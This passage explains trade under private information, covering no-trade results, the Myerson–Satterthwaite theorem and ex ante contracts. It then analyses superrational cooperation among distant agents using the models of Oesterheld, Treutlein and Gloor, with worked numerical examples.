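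Different priors therefore don't always lead to trade. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, give an example with five possible states. Suppose Ann will learn whether the state is one of 1 to 3 or one of 4 and 5, and Bill will learn whether it is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 to 5. Bill's prior gives each state a probability of one-fifth. Ann's gives one-sixth to each of the first three and one-quarter to each of the last two. After learning this information, each considers the remaining states equally likely, as they would if Ann shared Bill's prior, so they would not agree to a bet.

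They could have bet before learning anything, when Ann gave states 1 to 3 a total probability of 50 percent and Bill gave them 60 percent. But their priors differ only about what Ann will learn, and she can't be wrong about that once she has learned it.

People also trade far more on information than these theorems suggest. Halevy notes that even a small doubt about whether the other side is rational can restart trade. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* questions the theorems' assumptions because people who are still learning may not yet have a common prior about the world or correct beliefs about one another's strategies.

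### When the other side's information is useful

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, traders make no decisions about the goods once they own them. Bond and Eraslan (2007) show in *Information-based trade*, a University of Pennsylvania working paper, that people with a common prior can trade if the owner has to choose how to use the asset.

Suppose the asset is the debt of a troubled firm, and whoever owns the debt must decide whether to reorganise the firm or liquidate it. The firm is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Reorganising a sound firm makes the debt worth 2, and liquidating an unsound one makes it worth 1. The wrong choice makes the debt worthless. The seller and the buyer each have a private report that is right three times out of four.

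If the seller's report is good, she can expect 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 by reorganising. If it is bad, she does better to liquidate and expects 0.75. So if the buyer offers 0.8 whatever his own report, she sells only when her report is bad. The buyer knows this, and still expects to gain:

- If his own report is good, the two reports cancel out and the firm is equally likely to be sound or unsound. He reorganises and expects 0.5 × 2 = 1.
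- If his own report is also bad, the firm is 90 percent likely to be unsound. He liquidates and expects 0.9.

As in the company purchase, the seller's acceptance is bad news about the asset, but here the buyer can act on it. When the reports conflict, the seller, who has seen only the bad one, would have liquidated the asset and got 0.5 on average. The buyer gets 1 by reorganising. The sale gives the decision to the buyer, who knows both reports, and this creates the value that they share. Bond and Eraslan don't claim that trade is the best way to combine information. If the buyer had told the seller about his report, she could have made the same decision.

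### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both parties, because each has a motive to misstate what the deal is worth to them. A seller who would accept $400 may claim to need $600, while a buyer who would pay $600 may claim that he can't go above $400.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller with one object and one buyer, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere in some range. If the ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile, no procedure can do all of the following:

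- **Voluntary participation:** each party, knowing its own value, expects at least to break even.
- **Truthful reporting:** each party does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- **A balanced budget:** the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- **Efficiency:** the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Participation here means the interim condition in its weak form, which allows an expected gain of zero. The honesty requirement is less restrictive than it seems, because under any bargaining rules a mediator could ask both parties for their values and then make the moves that each would have made. If those moves were best responses to each other, neither party would have a reason to lie to the mediator. So if no honest procedure is efficient, haggling between parties who best respond to each other can't be efficient either.

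Suppose each party's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could claim it was only 0.7. Under an efficient procedure, a buyer who reports 0.7 gets the object 70 percent of the time, and each time it would be worth 0.1 more to this buyer than to one whose value really was 0.7. To give him no reason to lie, the procedure must leave him at least 0.07 better off, on average, than a buyer whose value really was 0.7.

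Adding up such differences in tiny steps shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller must gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need an average gain of at least 1/3, but making every beneficial trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the rest.

Without a subsidy, the parties trade under the best procedure only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The expected gains are 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 they would get by making every beneficial trade. They make only 56 percent of the beneficial trades, but the ones they miss are the least valuable.

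Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a game analysed by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. The buyer and the seller each name a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, with values in thousands of dollars, a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth $400 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, the seller asks for about $517 and the buyer offers about $483. They don't trade, though both would have gained at $500. Each accepts the risk of losing a deal like this one in return for a better price in the deals that go through.

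The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every beneficial trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites proofs that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A third party who can cover a deficit may also help, but not one who seeks profit. In the uniform case, a broker who controlled the trade and maximised its own profit would allow a sale only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2, which would halve the possible gains.

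Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, questions the assumption that each party correctly predicts how the other will behave. In experiments, people facing a new game often think only one or two steps ahead. In the midpoint game, traders who think one step ahead are too optimistic about the other's price, so they bargain too hard and lose much of the surplus. Those who think two steps ahead are too pessimistic, so they concede more and achieve higher total gains than in equilibrium. Wolitzky reports some support for the theory from union contract negotiations, where strikes seem to be more common and last longer when there is more uncertainty about what each side privately knows.

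### Agreeing before anyone knows

Both failures disappear if the parties can bind themselves at the ex ante stage. Suppose the two companies sign at $60 a share before anyone knows how the exploration turned out. The owners expect to gain $10 a share, because the shares are worth $50 to them on average, and the buyer expects to gain $15, because they are worth $75 to the buyer on average. The buyer can infer no bad news from the owners' acceptance, because the owners know no more than the buyer does.

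The seller and the buyer of the single object can also agree on a procedure before they learn their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with procedures that are honest, efficient and balanced, but that may give some parties an expected loss once they know their values. In the uniform case, one such procedure works as follows. Both report their values, the object goes to whoever reports the higher one, and the buyer pays the seller

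**1/4 + (v² − c²)/2**

whether or not the object changes hands. If the result is negative, the seller pays the buyer. Each does best by reporting honestly, and before learning their values each expects to gain 1/12.

| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Total expected gains | Does anyone who knows their own value expect to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 if both agree | 25% | 1/8 = 0.125 | No |
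| Trade if the values differ by at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | No |
| Make every beneficial trade, agreed ex ante | 50% | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | Yes |

Under the last procedure, a buyer who knows his value v expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12. He therefore expects to lose if his value is below about 0.41, and a seller expects to lose if her value is above about 0.59. For example, a buyer who discovers that the object is worth only 0.2 to him expects to lose about 0.06 and would like to withdraw. The parties therefore need a contract, or some other reason to trust each other to go through with the procedure.

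The parties also need to agree before they learn their private information. Two firms can sign a contract before a test drilling, but someone selling her childhood home already knows what it is worth to her. She can evaluate the deal ex ante only if she is willing to judge it by the beliefs she held before she knew this.

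## Compromise with parties one knows little about

Some parties to a compromise have to act without knowing whether the other side will do its part, what it wants, or even whether it exists. Someone selling a house, by contrast, can at least see whether the buyer has signed.

Suppose two villages on opposite banks of a river can each build half of a bridge, but have no way to send word across. If both build, each gains 10. A village that builds alone loses 2, and a village that doesn't build gets nothing either way. If the east village thinks the west will build with probability q, it expects to gain

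**10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2**

from building. It should therefore build only if q is more than one-sixth.

To estimate q, the east village has to ask whether the west expects to gain by its own beliefs. Suppose the east thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the west has any use for a bridge. Even if it does, the west will build only if it thinks the east has more than a 1/6 chance of building. If the east thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the west believes this, q is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent, and the east should not build. The west may reason in the same way, so neither village may build even though both want the bridge. If half a bridge cost 1 instead of 2, each village would gain 11 when both build, and the threshold would fall to 1/12. The east could then build at a lower q, and it would also have reason to raise its estimate of q, because the west's threshold would have fallen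 too.

### Cooperating with strangers who think alike

Neither village can exploit the other, because half a bridge is useless. More often, a party can enjoy other people's help without giving any. Confidence in the others is then no reason to join. Suppose helping costs a party a, and the others' help is worth B to it. If they will help with probability q₁ when it helps and q₀ when it doesn't, its expected gain from helping has the same form as Dana's in the game with twenty letters:

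**(q₁ − q₀) · B − a**

A party that thinks strangers are 90 percent likely to help it, whether or not it helps them, should keep its resources. It gains by helping only if its choice is correlated with a large enough change in theirs.

Among parties who can never affect one another, that change can come only from similar reasoning, which is the basis of superrational cooperation. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can raise her own utility by 1 or raise by 100 the utility of distant agents who care about other things, for instance by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Far away, an agent who cares about art and interesting events lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but also contains wars, lonely people and suffering animals. She could relieve much of this with little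 loss to her own goals. The two can't trade, but if they think alike, each can take her own decision to help as a sign that the other will help too.

The simplest model has k + 1 parties who all face the same choice. Each can produce a benefit of a for its own goals or a benefit of b for each of the k others. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, either everyone helps and each party gets kb, or nobody helps and each gets a. Helping therefore pays if

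**k · b > a**

If helping only adds d to the chance that each of the others helps, the condition becomes d · k · b > a.

The model also assumes symmetry, so that everyone gets as much help as everyone else. The help can be indirect. Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 to provide 3 to the next. Nobody can repay the agent who helped them, but if all three give, each gains 2. Oesterheld therefore recommends helping superrational agents even if they can't return the help, since others whom we can't repay may be able to help us. But suppose we add a fourth agent whom nobody can help, but who can give to the first. It would lose 1 by taking part, so it fails the participation condition even if its decision is perfectly correlated with theirs.

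The condition d · k · b > a makes cooperation look too easy in a large universe, because almost any correlation seems to be enough if k is in the trillions. But some of those distant agents share our values, and they too are more likely to help strangers if we do. Each one who works for someone else's goals is a loss by our values, so the loss from cooperating also grows with the number of agents.

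### Treutlein's model of unknown types

Treutlein's model includes this drawback. It has n players, each representing a civilisation in a separate universe. A player's type consists of its values and its circumstances, including what it can do for others. All players share a prior over the possible combinations of types. Each player updates on its own type but never learns anyone else's.

He again assumes that contributions from different players simply add up, and that each contribution depends only on the types of the giver and the receiver. Let p(t′ | t) be the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player having type t′. If uₜ′→ₜ is what a player of type t′ contributes to one of type t, then the expected utility of a player of type t is

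**EUₜ = uₜ→ₜ + (n − 1) · Σₜ′ p(t′ | t) · uₜ′→ₜ**

The first term is what the player does for itself, and the second is what it expects from everyone else. If n is large, the first term hardly matters. A compromise C then offers type t a gain over the disagreement point D if

**Σₜ′≠ₜ p(t′ | t) · [uₜ′→ₜ(C) − uₜ′→ₜ(D)] > p(t | t) · [uₜ→ₜ(D) − uₜ→ₜ(C)]**

The left side is the help type t expects from players with other values. The right side is what it expects to lose because players who share its values spend some of their effort on others. If a player is certain that everyone shares its type, the left side is zero and no trade is possible.

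In one of Treutlein's examples there are two types, and each player thinks any other player is equally likely to be of either type. A player can share, which gives 2 to every player including itself, or be selfish, which gives 3 to itself and everyone else of its type and nothing to the rest. Suppose all players choose alike:

| Number of other players | Each expects if all share | Each expects if all are selfish |
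|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 16.5 |

With only one other player, sharing is a mistake even under perfect correlation. Each player is certain of its own type and only 50 percent sure that the other player differs, so on average it expects three-quarters of the players to share its values. With more players, its certainty about its own type affects this average less. In a very large group, each player expects to gain from sharing if it thinks the probability that any other player is of the other type is above one-third, because with sharing it gains 2 from each player of the other type and loses 1 from each player of its own.

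Players may also doubt whether others reason superrationally. Treutlein handles this by dividing each type into cooperators and everyone else. The others act as they would have anyway, so they drop out of both sides of the condition. If n is large, the rarity of cooperators makes no difference as long as they are equally rare in every type. Compromise becomes less worthwhile for a player that expects cooperators to be more common among those who share its values. In the sharing game with equal numbers of each type, a player still expects to gain from sharing if it thinks 10 percent of its own type and 6 percent of the other type are cooperators, but not if it thinks only 4 percent of the other type are. Treutlein concludes that doubting whether a type will cooperate has the same effect as thinking that type less common.

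If every type gains, Treutlein proves that there is a consistent set of beliefs under which every player joins and is right to do so. But many plans can satisfy this condition, and beliefs under which everyone stays selfish are consistent too. Players who can't communicate therefore have to guess which compromise the others have in mind. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point, an option people expect one another to choose because it stands out. He doesn't model what happens if players guess differently.

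### Which beliefs are the prior

The model uses the beliefs that each player holds after updating on its own type. These beliefs can still serve as the priors by which a compromise should offer each party a gain, because a probability is prior or posterior only relative to a particular piece of information. The probability p(t′ | t) is posterior to learning one's own type and prior to learning anything about the others. Treutlein therefore applies the interim form of the participation condition, which he prefers because it lets players of different types hold different beliefs.

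One could judge the compromise from even earlier, before learning one's own type, as an updateless player might. *Acausal trade*, which introduces a series of blog posts about agents who never interact, deliberately excludes this. Someone who wants to maximise one quantity has no duty to increase another merely because they could have been born wanting that instead. According to the post, if agents did accept such a duty, they might all maximise one universal utility function.

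In one of Treutlein's cases, each player independently has a three-quarters chance of being type 1 and a one-quarter chance of being type 2. Learning one's own type is no evidence about anyone else's, so both types believe that three-quarters of the other players are type 1. Utility rises with the square root of the resources that serve a player's goals. On a suitable scale, type 1 expects a utility of 0.75 and type 2 expects 0.25 without a compromise.

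Treutlein applies a version of the Nash bargaining solution that weights each type by its prior probability, and gets about 0.92 for type 1 and 0.39 for type 2. Every player, of either type, then devotes about 85 percent of its resources to type 1's goals and 15 percent to type 2's. Type 1 gains about 23 percent and type 2 about 55 percent. Type 2, the rarer type, accepts this uneven split because it also believes that most of the other players have type 1's values.

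The prior still affects how the players divide the gains. Treutlein takes the weights from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who chose them so that splitting one type into two identical ones would leave the bargain unchanged. With equal weights, type 1 would get about 0.88 and type 2 about 0.48, and every player would devote 23 percent of its resources to type 2's goals. If type 1 players assume Harsanyi and Selten's weights while type 2 players assume equal weights, both types still gain, with type 1 getting about 0.91 and type 2 about 0.41.

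### The double decrease

Treutlein thinks players will more often consider their own type more common than other players do. The gains from compromise then shrink faster than the players' belief in one another.

*Acausal trade* describes agents in separate rooms. Each exists with some probability, acts only in its own room, and can lower its own utility to raise another's. Suppose there are two rooms, and an agent must give up x²/2 of its own utility to raise the other's by x, so each further unit of help requires a larger sacrifice. If both agents certainly exist, the best symmetrical deal has each raise the other's utility by 1. Each gives up ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½. If each thinks there is only an even chance that the other exists, the best symmetrical deal has each give only ½. Each then gives up ⅛ and expects to receive ½ × ½ = ¼, for an expected net gain of ⅛. Halving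 the probability cuts the gain to a quarter of its size, because the other agent is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if it does. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with observing this "double decrease".

The same thing happens in Treutlein's model with square-root utilities. Suppose there are two equally common types, and each player gives the other type a probability of b. Every player has one unit of resources and spends a fraction x on the other type's goals. Ignoring what a player does for itself, its expected utility per player is

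**(1 − b) · √(1 − x) + b · √x**

Without a deal, x is zero and this is 1 − b. To find the best x, set the derivative to zero, which gives √x / √(1 − x) = b / (1 − b), and therefore

**x = b² / (b² + (1 − b)²)**

With this split, expected utility is √(b² + (1 − b)²), so the proportional gain is √(b² + (1 − b)²) / (1 − b) − 1. Treutlein calculates the share of expected utility that goes to the other type, which in this model happens to equal that type's share of resources.

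If b is small, the gain is close to half the square of b / (1 − b). A player who assigns a 10 percent probability to the other type should spend only 1.2 percent of its resources on that type's goals, and gains 0.6 percent.

The picture is different if utility rises with the logarithm of resources. Each player should then spend exactly the fraction b on the other type's goals, so its contribution falls in proportion to its belief. If a player has r units of resources, and receiving none is worth zero, the gains are as follows:

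| Belief in the other type | Resources given, square root | Gain, square root | Resources given, logarithm | Gain, logarithm, r = 100 | Gain, logarithm, r = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

Logarithmic utility makes a small share very valuable. If there are a billion units of resources, a tenth of them provides 89 percent of the utility of having them all, compared with 32 percent under square-root utility. Players can therefore serve each other well while giving up little. Treutlein connects this to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where reaching a deal matters far more than one's share of it.

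The contrast holds wherever we place the zero of the utility scale, although the percentages change. As b falls from 50 to 10 percent, the absolute gain shrinks by a factor of 37 with square-root utility and by a factor of less than 6 with logarithmic utility and a billion units of resources. If utility were proportional to resources, players who thought their own type more common could gain nothing by dividing resources between the two goals. They would need another source of gains, such as each being better placed to serve the other's goals. With b at 10 percent, a unit of a player's resources would then have to do more than nine times as much for the other type's goals as for the player's own.

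These calculations assume each player knows what the other type believes. If two types are equally common under a common prior, their beliefs in each other must be equal, so a player who puts b at 25 percent can infer that the other type does too. Without a common prior, the player can't infer this. Suppose type 1 is 25 percent sure of type 2 and gives 10 percent of its resources to type 2, as the formula recommends. But type 2 thinks only 1 percent of players are type 1. Even if type 2 expects that 10 percent in return, it will give up at most 0.64 percent of its own resources. Type 1 then gets about 0.73, less than the 0.75 it would have had without a compromise.

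Treutlein says that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis". Type 1 could have gained from a smaller exchange, but only by working out what a stranger believes about other strangers.

### When ignorance helps

Knowing little can also make agreement easier. When agents know nothing about each other's habits, a party's own reasoning may be the best evidence it has of what the others will do. As Oesterheld puts it, "Lack of knowledge is evidential power". If we have watched people make similar choices many times, our own decision adds little evidence about what they will do next. He therefore expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth, who have plenty of other evidence about one another.

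Not knowing one's own position can also help. Suppose the four agents who can each give up 1 to provide 3 to another don't yet know their places. If all of them agree to give, their gifts provide 12 in total, so each expects to give up 1 and receive 3, for a net gain of 2. Once they know their places, the agent whom nobody can help will refuse. The other three can continue without it, though the first of them will get 3 instead of 6.

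Not knowing how others act may strengthen the connection between the parties' choices, but not knowing what others value makes each gift less useful, because the giver may not know what to give.

A party may also misjudge how closely its reasoning resembles other people's. Gloor, in the CLR post, calls one form of this "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following. He illustrates it with two invented value systems. Straightforwardists want things that most other parties also want. They decide that nobody needs to think hard about unusual values, and expect to do well when others think equally crudely. Complicatedists have unusual goals and fear that everyone will overlook them, so they spend their effort protecting other obscure values.

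Both have chosen a rule based on their own position. A Straightforwardist is drawn to crude thinking because it favours Straightforwardists, and an agent with other values lacks that reason. Each can expect the other to reciprocate only if it follows a rule that it would also have followed in the other's place.

### Dealing with values one knows

Gloor advises cooperating mainly with value systems one already knows. He argues that adding participants doesn't multiply the benefits, because each newcomer brings resources but also claims a share of everyone else's. He agrees that including everyone would be best if we could work out every participant's goals without any effort. But it takes much longer to find out how best to serve three hundred value systems than three.

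The square-root model supports him. Suppose half of all players share a player's values, and the rest are divided equally among m other types, all in the same position. If every type takes part, the gain is

**√(1 + 1/m) − 1**

This is 41 percent with one other type, 15 percent with three, and 5 percent with ten. The total weight of other values is the same in each case, but with more types, each type divides its resources among more goals.

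When there are three other types, a player who deals with all of them gains 15 percent, while one who deals with only one of them gains 5.4 percent. If there are three hundred other types, each adds less than a thousandth of 1 percent, so learning what one more type wants is probably not worth the effort. This is a reason to start with common and familiar values, though the order would matter less with logarithmic utilities.

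Gloor sketches a procedure for people who want to try this. They would include only values they can observe on Earth, and weight them by the number and influence of their supporters who take superrational cooperation seriously. They would then adjust the weights for accidents of history that have made some values more popular than they might have been. To avoid neglecting rare values, they would sometimes draw one at random and study how to serve it. He warns that the procedure relies on intuition at many points, and that it isn't obvious any gains would remain after all the possible mistakes.

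Gloor also thinks it is safer to work on priorities that several value systems share than to specialise in serving somebody else's goals. The formula for the expected gain from helping shows why. Suppose a party's favourite project is worth 10 to it, a shared project is worth 8, and a project that serves only strangers is worth nothing. The party gives up 2 by choosing the shared project and 10 by serving the strangers. If the others' help would be worth 40, the party expects to gain from the shared project when choosing it makes their help more than 5 percentage points likelier. Serving the strangers would have to make it more than 25 points likelier. Parties with unusual goals have fewer shared projects to choose from, so this caution disadvantages them.

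### The case for expecting no gain

A more radical objection is that people know too little to expect anything from such a compromise. For my decision to be evidence about a distant agent's, we must have similar decision theories, draw conclusions in similar ways, and have seen similar evidence. The agents most likely to meet these conditions are near-copies of me, and they probably share my values. In Treutlein's terms, p(t | t) is then nearly 1, and there is little to trade.

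Other agents might meet the conditions by a different route, but sceptics think such a connection would be fragile. The same person might judge an argument differently depending on her mood or on who told her about it. The agents who have different values and still decide as I do would also be an odd selection of superrational agents, so a good theory of what distant civilisations want in general could be a poor guide to what they want. On this view, serving strangers' goals is more likely to waste effort than to bring anything in return, so one should carry on as if no compromise existed.

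Appealing to the number of agents doesn't answer this objection, because that number multiplies both sides of Treutlein's condition. Oesterheld answers that we can get at least weak evidence about others' values, for instance by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape what intelligent beings care about. This addresses the doubt about what superrational agents want, but it doesn't establish that the agents whose decisions match ours are typical of superrational agents in general.

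To include both doubts in the square-root model, suppose b is 25 percent and help meant for the other type's goals serves them only half the time and otherwise does nothing. Each player then receives half as much useful help as before, and the gain falls from 5.4 to 1.4 percent. With logarithmic utilities and a billion units, the gain falls from 30 to 14 percent. If misdirected help did as much harm as successful help did good, the expected value of the help would be zero, and neither player would gain under either kind of utility.

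Even a positive gain may be smaller than the cost of finding out how to achieve it. Suppose every participant has to spend some fraction of its resources on studying the others' values before it can help them at all. In the square-root model, the most it can afford to spend turns out to equal the share of resources it would give away:

| Belief in the other type | Most a player can spend on research, square root | Most a player can spend on research, logarithm, r = 10⁹ |
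|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 83% |

A sceptic who puts b at 10 percent and thinks returns grow with the square root of resources should therefore stay out unless the research takes very few resources. Someone who agrees with her about every probability, but thinks that returns are logarithmic and resources vast, should probably join. They disagree about how quickly returns diminish, which they can investigate without knowing anything about distant agents.

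The sceptic may also refuse to name an exact probability and say only that b is between zero and 25 percent. If she judges a deal by the least favourable figure in that range, she will decline it however large the returns. If she instead averages over the range, she can weigh an expected gain against what she would give up. Treutlein's condition applies only in the second case, because his players always assign exact probabilities.

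Oesterheld's practical recommendations require less knowledge than a detailed compromise would. He suggests promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, which many value systems are likely to favour. He also wants to ensure that our descendants cooperate superrationally, since they will be better at finding out what other agents value.
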